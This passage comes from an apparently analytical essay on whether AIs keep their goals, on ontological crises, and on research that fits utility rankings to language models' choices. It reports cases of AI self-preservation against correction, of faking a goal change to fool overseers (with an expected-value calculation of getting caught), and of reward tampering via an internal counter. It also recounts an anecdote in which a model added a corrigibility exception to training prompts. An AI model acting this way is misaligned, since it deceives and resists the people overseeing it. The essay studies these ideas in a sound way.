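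Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an agent will readily drop a subgoal when it finds a better way to reach its final goals. He considers keeping final goals more fundamental, in a sense, than staying alive. If the tree AI survived but came to prefer benches, as many trees would be lost as if it were deleted with no copy to carry on.

The comparison works only if the AI can predict which of its actions would change its utility function, and Dennis explicitly requires the AI to be intelligent enough to do so.

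Suppose developers offer the tree AI an update that would make it more efficient but might overwrite its goal. It would plant 100 trees without the update, 130 with the update if its goal survived, and only today's 10 if its goal were overwritten. An AI that never considered losing its goal would accept the update. So would one that put the chance of its goal surviving at 80%, since it would expect to plant 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 10 = 106 trees. If the AI could read its own code well enough to predict whether its goal would survive, it would install the update only when the goal was safe, and could expect to plant 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 100 = 124 trees. Self-knowledge is worth 18 trees to this AI because it lets the AI avoid updates that would overwrite its goal.

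The argument does not hold for every set of goals, though. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in discussing self-preservation, that a means to one goal may not serve an agent's whole set of final goals. The same is true of goal preservation. An AI that wanted trees and also wanted its developers to be able to correct it might achieve its goals less well overall if it blocked a correction.

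In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that reasoning like Bostrom's also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If a forestry company would plant the missing 90 trees whenever the AI stopped, keeping the goal would not change the number of trees, so it is hard to see how keeping it would promote anything.

### When switching pays

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

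- Others can perceive its goals and will deal with it only if they trust them.
- Others have preferences about its goals, which it wants to satisfy or frustrate.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that compassion motivates.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store than it is worth.

The last of these might apply to the tree AI if it had a complicated rule for comparing palms with ferns. If storing the rule used resources for 2 trees, and there was a 1% chance that it would ever make a difference of 50 trees, the AI would do better to delete it.

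Bostrom's human example is a person who decides to have a child. They may not like children now, but they expect to come to value the child for its own sake. They might want to become someone who cares in that way, or they might want the experience of being a parent and accept the change of values that comes with it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, focus on cases in which other agents reward an AI for changing its goal. Suppose some landowners will lend the tree AI their fields only if it comes to value their interests as well as trees. With the extra land, it would plant 120 trees. It should then change its goal, because doing so serves the goal it has now.

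Miller and colleagues argue that the AI may need to switch goals even though it could treat the landowners just as well without switching, because the landowners may be responding to the goal itself. A promise of good treatment wouldn't satisfy them, because they could foresee that the AI would have no reason to keep its word once it had the land. In the paper's most extreme example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you unless your utility function changes.

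The AI would do better still if it could fake the change. Suppose a successful deception would yield 150 trees and getting caught would yield none. If c is the chance of getting caught, faking yields 150 × (1 − c) expected trees, which is more than 120 only if c is below 20%. The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser in this position. It considers pretending, decides the risk is too high, and actually changes its goals to give its programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips. It later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to.

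A real change of goal could protect people better than the incentive to cooperate that Bach described, because it would last. An AI that cooperates only because it expects to meet the engineer again may stop when it no longer needs her. But an AI has a reason to change its goal only if it cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. Miller and colleagues think that an AI that rapidly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its original goal. AIs competing with many equals for survival might instead give up almost all of their original goals and converge on nearly the same utility function.

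The goals that others reward needn't be kind or honest ones. An AI that has to split $100 with someone could gain by acquiring an enormous aversion to any share below $80, provided the other party could see it. (Two AIs that both did this would get nothing.)

Miller and colleagues also explain why an AI might not want to become incapable of lying. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. If everyone knew the AI couldn't lie, it would announce when its castle was strong, so attackers would infer from its silence that the castle was weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, it loses 50 on average if it is known to be unable to lie, but only 10 if attackers know it might lie.

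A series of changes can also leave an AI with the opposite of its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because under their mixed goal the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change served the goal it had at the time. It could have avoided this if, at the first change, it had also adopted a strong aversion to any later change that would set back its original goal.

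### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

In all these cases, the AI uses its present goal to judge whether it should adopt a new one. In 2025 the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler questioned whether rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Predictions about superintelligence usually assume only means-rationality, since the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligent agent to have pointless ends. The three philosophers argue that an agent can drop a goal without any failure of means-rationality, which they call the timing problem.

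Suppose the tree AI does all of Monday's planting, lets its goal lapse that night, and plants nothing on Tuesday. It never failed to pursue a goal it had at the time, because by Tuesday it no longer had the goal.

The natural objection is that it did fail on Monday, because keeping the goal was a means to getting Tuesday's trees. One critic imagines a woman who wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and isn't doing something necessary to get one.

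Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this. They agree that it is normally irrational to give up means you will need later, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. The wall can stay unpainted only after the woman has stopped wanting to paint it, so leaving it unpainted isn't a failure to achieve any goal she still has.

The exception seems hard to justify if a goal is about how the world turns out, because on the first day she wants the wall to be blue on the second day and can already see that it won't be. The exception is more plausible if having a goal means only intending to do something for as long as the intention lasts.

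Another reply is that Bostrom's conclusion was a prediction, which doesn't need a norm of rationality. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), the classical view, including Bostrom's, treats instrumental goals as structural properties of optimisation. On this reading, the tree AI keeps its goal because of how it scores its options, whether or not changing the goal would be irrational. The table compares three ways of scoring the same choice, assuming a bench matters as much to a bench-lover as a tree does to a tree-lover.

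| How the AI scores the future | Keep valuing trees | Switch to benches |
|---|---|---|
| Every day by today's goal | 100 | 10 |
| Each day by the goal it will have that day | 100 | 510 |
| Today only | 10 | 10 |

An AI has a reason to keep its current goal only if it judges every future day by that goal. If it instead judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it would switch to an easier goal, and would do even better with a trivial one, such as valuing the grains of sand already on the nearest beach. If it considers only today, it is indifferent to whether its goal changes later, so it might drop the goal for no reason.

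Southan accepts much of this reply. He told critics online that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that the timing problem isn't a prediction about what any agent will do. An AI might well keep its goals because its developers built it to evaluate the future by its present values. But that assumes a particular kind of AI, and the original thesis was meant to hold for any superintelligence, however alien.

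He is right that the prediction needs the assumption, but the assumption seems reasonable for AIs that developers train to do long tasks. An AI that might swap its goal for an easier one overnight would be useless for a year of planting, and one that considered only the current day couldn't plan the year. Developers would probably notice either fault and train it away.

They might still be wrong about which goal they had made stable. If the tree AI has an internal counter that records its progress, it might learn to raise the number directly and stop planting. Miller and colleagues say that people had misunderstood the AI's goal and that the goal itself hadn't changed, because the AI had wanted a high number all along and planted trees only to get one.

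### When the old goal no longer picks anything out

An AI could keep its goal unchanged and still lose track of what the goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its utility function assigns numbers to states of that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may have nothing to apply to. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *Ontological crisis*, gives a human example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild goals that made sense only within that faith.

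De Blanc describes an AI that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. It defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its new model may not include them. Totschnig made a similar point about the meaning of "paper clip", but de Blanc tried to calculate what the agent should do next.

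His method translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If φ(s | x) is the probability that the new state x corresponds to the old state s, the new utility function is

U′(x) = φ(s₁ | x)U(s₁) + φ(s₂ | x)U(s₂) + …

A program chooses φ and a translation in the other direction so that the two models match as closely as possible in what they predict about the effects of the agent's actions and about its observations.

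De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, matched the places next to the ends in the same way, and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The translated goal is to be at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

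But suppose the agent had wanted to be in the second place from the left. The same translation gives the second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The 0.5 comes entirely from the method of translation, since nobody who wrote the original goal had any view about the middle place. Yet the agent would now turn down the middle place for a 60% chance of the second.

De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, works only for certain kinds of model and takes too much computation for large ones. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal referred only to its own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects such a goal because people want the agent to affect the world, and it might learn to manipulate its inputs instead.

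The argument for goal preservation is little help when an AI has to translate its goal into a new model. The tree AI could compare 100 trees with 10 because it knew what a tree was. If two translations of its goal differ on what counts as a tree, the AI can't use the old goal to choose between them, because that goal is defined only for the old model.

A bad translation might be harmless if it left the AI obviously confused, but one that was nearly right would be harder to notice. Suppose the grid AI wants the villagers' consent to an outage, and at first understands consent as something people give when asked. Later it adopts a model in which a villager is a set of predictable responses, and the closest match for consent is a high probability that the villager would say yes. It would then have no reason to ask anyone, yet it could truthfully report that it had never decided to stop caring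 about consent.

### Goals that shift as an AI thinks

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks such changes are normal. Her obliqueness thesis holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She rejects both the view that final goals converge as intelligence increases and a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that building an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She doesn't think an agent divides neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

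One of Taylor's arguments is that people can describe the same agent with different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose planting on a hill yields 50 trees in any year, while planting in a valley yields 80 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one. An AI that thinks wet and dry years are equally likely, and values every tree at 1, scores the hill at 50 and the valley at 45. Another AI thinks a wet year is twice as likely as a dry one, but values each tree at 0.5 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one. It scores the hill at 33.3 and the valley at 30. Its scores are always two-thirds of the first AI's, so the two always make the same choices. Taylor infers that if beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too.

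This doesn't seem to follow. The two AIs would still agree after any new evidence about the weather, so the ambiguity is in how an observer describes them. It doesn't show that either would want something different if it became more intelligent. Taylor considers this argument weaker than another, that only very intelligent agents could come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility. But that second argument depends on the disputed claim that intelligence makes preferences consistent.

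Taylor's argument from ontological change is better. More intelligent agents tend to have more accurate models, and those models may not contain the things their earlier goals were about. One commenter suggested that someone might yet find a general method for translating between any two ontologies. Taylor answered that a new theory rarely just adds detail to an old one, so the translation has to distort something. One could look for the translation with the least distortion, but she thinks choosing how to measure distortion would itself express a preference. De Blanc's method requires such a choice, because it needs a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are.

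Taylor also draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. As it runs, its probabilities for statements that can't be proved or disproved become more consistent with one another, but where they end up isn't fixed in advance. If an AI worked out what it valued in a similar way, more thought would keep adjusting its values, and two AIs could still end up with different ones. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are closely connected, but says it isn't clear how to measure this.

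These points make it less likely that an AI would keep a goal unchanged through a large increase in its own intelligence. They don't refute Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that most combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

### What the AI would need to understand

An AI's goals would usually be more stable if it knew how its own software works. It could back up its utility function, test updates on a copy and correct accidental drift, which researchers also look for in language models. Bostrom suggests that people may let their values drift because they don't know exactly what those values are, a reason that wouldn't apply to an AI with a precise record of its values. The engineer might not want this stability, because if the grid AI could trace the 0.9 it assigned to a lockout to particular parts of its software, it would also know which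 of her edits to resist.

An AI could learn where a goal came from and still have it, just as an engineer can know why she craves cigarettes and still crave them. It would reconsider the goal only if it also cared whether somebody had chosen its goals for a reason.

An AI's understanding of its position among other agents could lead it to change a goal or to keep it. If the AI learns that people can read its goals and will switch it off if they dislike them, it has a reason to adopt goals they can accept. If it then finds that they can't tell a real change from a fake one, it has a reason to keep the old goal and pretend to have changed it.

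The most unsettling discoveries are probably about the concepts used to define a goal, because the AI may have no earlier standard for deciding what to do about them. People could also easily miss these discoveries. An engineer who checked every month that the grid AI still gave consent the same weight would not notice a change in what it counted as consent unless she checked that too.

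## Whether language models' choices fit a single ordering

To measure every month how much weight a language model gives to consent, the engineer could ask it to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times and see whether one ranking fits its answers. Several research groups have tried this since 2025. They disagree about whether the models have a single ordering, largely because they use different tests.

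### Fitting utilities to thousands of choices

The best-known study is *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues released in February 2025. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, listing each outcome first in half of them, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

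They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these frequencies. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), because its utility may fluctuate from one question to the next. The probability that the language model chooses x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose "the hospital keeps its power" has an average utility of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and "the engineer stays in charge" has 0.2 and 0.8. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the hospital about 84% of the time.

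Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about roughly 9,000 of them, concentrating on outcomes whose utilities seemed close. They tested the fit by using the utilities to predict which outcome the model would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were right 92% of the time for GPT-4o, and 50% of the time for a program that answered at random.

Across 23 models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models were also more decisive and had fewer preference cycles. Mazeika and colleagues say that cycles fell below 1% of triples for the largest models. They give GPT-4o's figure as a logarithm, −1.61, which would be about 2.5% if the base is 10. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

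The method is a poor test of completeness, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report a gap in its preferences. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and used "A" to express this. But a gap could produce the same answers. Gustafsson's test could distinguish indifference from a gap, in this case by adding a small sum such as $50 to the $3,000.

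### Gambles, delays and human lives

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. They fitted a utility to each gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The two values could have differed, because the outcome utilities came from how often the model chose each outcome, not from its choices between gambles. The gap between them was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between MMLU score and error. It also shrank with capability for uncertain events, such as an election, whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. No model matched expected utility exactly.

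Their results on delayed rewards fit a stable ordering less well. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On one such curve, a reward's value is its size divided by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. Then $1,050 in a month is worth only $955, less than $1,000 now. But $1,050 in 13 months is worth $457, slightly more than $1,000 in 12 months, which is worth $455. An agent that always measured delays from the present would plan to wait for the larger sum and change its mind a year later.

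To find out how models value human lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries. For each country they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives, and worked out how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's.

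These exchange rates are much less certain than the existence of a bias. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries, and one life from the first has a utility 1.15 higher than one from the second. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10. If the difference were 0.8, the rate would be about 5, so a modest error in the utilities can halve the rate. The questions also describe observations about the world without saying what else is true. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer is already cured might place little value on news of a cure.

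Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. More capable models tended to be more averse to reversing their strongest preferences. This bears on whether an AI would keep its goals, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

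### Cycles and position bias

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models from ten providers chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they chose. The tasks came from a set of 200 Quora-style questions, most of them real, and a set of 180 work tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers many occupations.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had cycles less often (a correlation of −0.67). But a cycle can come from the order of the options as well as from inconsistent values. If a model always picks the first option and the researchers randomise the order, its choices between three tasks amount to three coin tosses. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so it will have cycles in a quarter of all triples. Some models came close to always picking the first option. When two work tasks were equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B favoured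 the one listed first by 257 to 1.

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that, given two equally attractive options, would pick the same position at least 76% of the time. On the Quora questions, the correlation across the remaining 14 models weakened to −0.60. The correlation based only on the models' ranks weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the work tasks, the correlation across 13 models was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no trend. With all 20 models included, the work-task correlation had been between −0.41 and −0.62 using four other measures of capability.

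Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but less helpful for finding out whether capable models have better-ordered values, since a model may become less sensitive to position without changing what it values. *Utility Engineering* treats position-dependent choices, such as always answering "A", as indifference rather than incoherence.

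All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear. At the average effect size, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

### One noisy ranking or several

A model that gives different answers to the same question might have one ranking and apply it unreliably. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. The condition requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices:

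p(A over C) ≥ max( p(A over B), p(B over C) ).

A single ranking satisfies this condition if the same kind of random noise affects every option independently. If A is one step above B, and B is one step above C, then A is two steps above C, and noise is less likely to reverse the larger gap. In a standard version of this noise model with steps of 1, A beats B 73% of the time, as B does C, and A beats C 88% of the time. A language model that matched the first two rates but chose A over C only 60% of the time would violate the condition, even though its choices would contain no cycle.

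Chawla and colleagues gave seven models four sets of 50 items and asked them which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the models' choices were more inconsistent than a single noisy ranking could explain, and the inconsistency persisted when the researchers held the wording and order of the questions fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

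That example is a true cycle, which no single ranking can explain. Other violations are weaker evidence against a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues say their test covers the statistical model in *Utility Engineering*, but that model gives each outcome its own noise level. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula gives 63% for A over B, 92% for B over C and only 74% for A over C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the outcomes have a single ranking.

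Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several rankings. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is perfectly consistent, but the average choices form a cycle. (The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.)

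They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices and tested it on unseen pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted the choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the dilemmas had the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. But one ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the dilemmas, and its choices there still violated strong stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of rankings can't explain all the violations.

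A model can also have several rankings without having conflicting values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, apparently because it was confused about Denver's size.

### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or physical care. The researchers used six sets of acts, ranging from more to less severe, and presented each set to each model in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They took the probability of each answer from the model's first word, without letting it reason beforehand.

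In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices the model made more often in each pair fit a single ranking. The model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only eight sets. GPT-5.2's choices fit a single ranking most often, in ten of its 12 sets. But reversing the order of the acts changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking. All four put violations of physical care first and disloyalty last. Three of the averaged rankings differed from every ranking that the same model had followed in a single set, so averaging can create an ordering that the model never used. This is a good reason to be cautious about *Utility Engineering*, which averages over the two orders in which a pair of options can be presented, although averaging over order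 alone is much less drastic than also averaging over different acts.

### Portfolios and hotel rooms

Models were more consistent when the options were simple and numerical. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between portfolios that differed only in expected return and risk. After the researchers averaged over both orders of presentation, the models never systematically preferred a portfolio that was worse on both measures. Eleven of them were consistent in at least 95% of the triples tested, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 86%.

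A simple utility function fitted most of the models well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40. Qwen 3 14B, with β = 0.003, scores them at 4.6 and 6.8 and takes the risky one. Ministral 3 8B, with β = 0.011, scores them at 3.6 and −7.2 and takes the safe one.

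But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This matters for expected utility, which depends on both.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models estimated how much a customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, given a short description of the customer's tastes. Suppose room A costs $200 and room B costs $250, and a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $240 for A and $300 for B. B is then the better deal by $10. If the model also estimates that B would have to be $20 cheaper to be as attractive as A, no single set of dollar values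 fits all three estimates.

Ford and colleagues found that no such set fitted all of any model's answers. The best fit left a typical error of 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19–45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2–13% of comparisons. The test assumes that a dollar matters equally whatever the customer spends, which may be false for someone on a tight budget. It also concerns a model's judgements about somebody else, so inconsistent answers might reflect poor estimates rather than conflicting preferences of its own.

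### How the same choices can pass one test and fail another

Some of the disagreement comes from the studies asking different questions. A model can evaluate a portfolio with two numbers by a simple calculation, but an act of disloyalty has many features that it might weigh differently each time. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models satisfied the axioms of expected utility more often when they reasoned before answering. Wasson and colleagues didn't let models reason, and might have found more consistency if they had. But wording can still change a reasoning model's preferences, as when Tak and colleagues prompted one to be fearful and it almost never gambled.

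The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as having one ordering. The table applies three tests to invented choices between three options.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ranking fits the more frequent choices | Strong stochastic transitivity | A mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 63% | 92% | 74% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Yes | No | No |
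| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |

No mixture of rankings fits the third row. If the model's ranking put A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, it would do both at least 80% of the time, so the model would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

*Utility Engineering* measures accuracy by whether a ranking predicts the more frequent choice, so the ranking ABC would score 100% on the first three rows. Chawla and colleagues would count the last three rows as violations. The table also helps explain why their results appear to conflict with those of Wasson and colleagues, who found that a mixture fitted only 13 of the 60 sets. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to fit the probabilities exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked whether it predicted unseen choices better than one ranking, which it can do without an exact fit.

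A strict test can also detect violations too small to matter. The average excess violation that Chawla and colleagues measured ranged from about 9 percentage points for one model on the car dilemmas to 0.02 for another on city populations. But a ranking can fit well on average and still contain important errors. A ranking that is correct for 92% of the 124,750 pairs in *Utility Engineering* would be wrong for roughly 10,000 of them.

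The order in which options are listed affects a model's choice mostly when the model has no strong preference between them. If the hospital and the engineer's authority are nearly tied, a ranking that predicts most of the model's other choices might not help her, and the listing order could decide whether the model locks her out.

### What a good fit doesn't establish

A single ordering can fit a model's choices without reflecting its preferences. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations. The model ranked the cities by size because the question asked for the larger one, so the ranking isn't evidence that it wants cities to be large. Similarly, a model that has to name the better outcome might be reporting what people usually consider better.

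Buchanan and Foster point out that a language model scores every possible next word, and that these scores have the same mathematical form as utilities with random noise. This is true of any language model, even one that has learned nothing, much as Shah could construct a utility function for a twitching robot. The scores are evidence of a preference only if they stay consistent across different questions.

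A model's choices may also depend on the role it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same model can therefore produce very different orderings on request, and the ordering researchers find without such an instruction may belong to the assistant character it plays by default.

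The best evidence that models represent utilities internally comes from another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, who trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. The formulas did little better than chance for a small model, but for Llama 3.3 70B they predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. So the larger model's activity contains information about how it will rank outcomes, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose. The formulas might be detecting something related, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds.

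Developers can also change the ordering. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on unseen questions rose from 73% to 91%. Buchanan and Foster trained one version of the same model to be nearly indifferent to risk and another to be more averse to it. In both studies, the researchers chose the new preferences, and the model acquired them without having to judge whether they were better than its old ones.

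## Whether measured preferences govern what models do

Researchers fitted these rankings to answers of "A" or "B". Suppose the grid AI almost always picks "the hospital keeps its power" over "the factory keeps its power". That would matter more to the engineer if the AI also wrote a better repair plan when the hospital depended on it. Expected-utility theory implies that it should, as long as the AI believes that a better plan makes the hospital safer and the extra effort takes little away from its other goals.

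### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, using the same method as *Utility Engineering*. The outcomes were government policies or numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations of model and type of outcome.

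They then had the models write essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and a matching entry for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models, which couldn't see what the sponsor had promised, compared the two entries in both orders and voted for the better one.

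Across 8,400 comparisons, the entry for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. This is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable effect, and a larger gap in utility between outcomes didn't raise the win rate. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

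When Zhou and Ackerman added a sentence urging the model to do well, those entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. This showed that the judges could tell good work from bad and that the models had not already been doing their best. The added sentence lengthened the incident reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred prize lengthened them by fewer than two. Calling the model a "world-class" translator or essayist instead of a "skilled" one also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

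Prizes for harmful causes did affect the writing. Entries written for them won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no prize, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the models may have been reacting to harmful text without weighing any consequences.

This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as general incentives, at least in these seven models, which did not include the most capable ones available. It is weaker evidence that the models have no such preferences, because a model might doubt that an unnamed sponsor would save anyone. It might also keep the quality of its work separate from its preferences, like a surgeon who would save a child before an old man if she had to choose, but operates equally carefully on both.

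Some of the preferences may also exist only because the models had to pick a side. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to questions about saving citizens of different countries. GPT-4o chose the neutral option every time.

Preferences seem to predict behaviour better when the behaviour is a choice. Wang and colleagues had models do the tasks they picked, and the models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising lists, than when it was creative. They also favoured tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when left to write freely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their donation advice, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Whether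 to lock the engineer out is a choice, so a measured preference might predict it even if it couldn't predict the quality of a repair plan.

One user's experience suggests that a model's preferences may also affect the quality of its work. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception for changes that the model found abhorrent, and the training then failed to make the model consent to objectionable retraining. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal. Claude later said it had probably copied the clause, so the exception could have come from a habit of phrasing instead of a preference.

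### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A planner with fixed aims should do the same thing whenever it faces the same situation with the same beliefs, unless its best options are tied. Suppose the engineer simulates the same storm ten times. If the grid AI locks her out every time, it may well be pursuing some aim. But no single aim explains its behavior well if it locks her out three times, phones her four times and obeys her three times.

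Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by asking models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

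For example, suppose an AI's repair to a program passes a certain test in 20% of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the target is 1 and the average squared error is 0.8. The average score is 0.2, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which leaves a variance of 0.16. The error-incoherence is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2.

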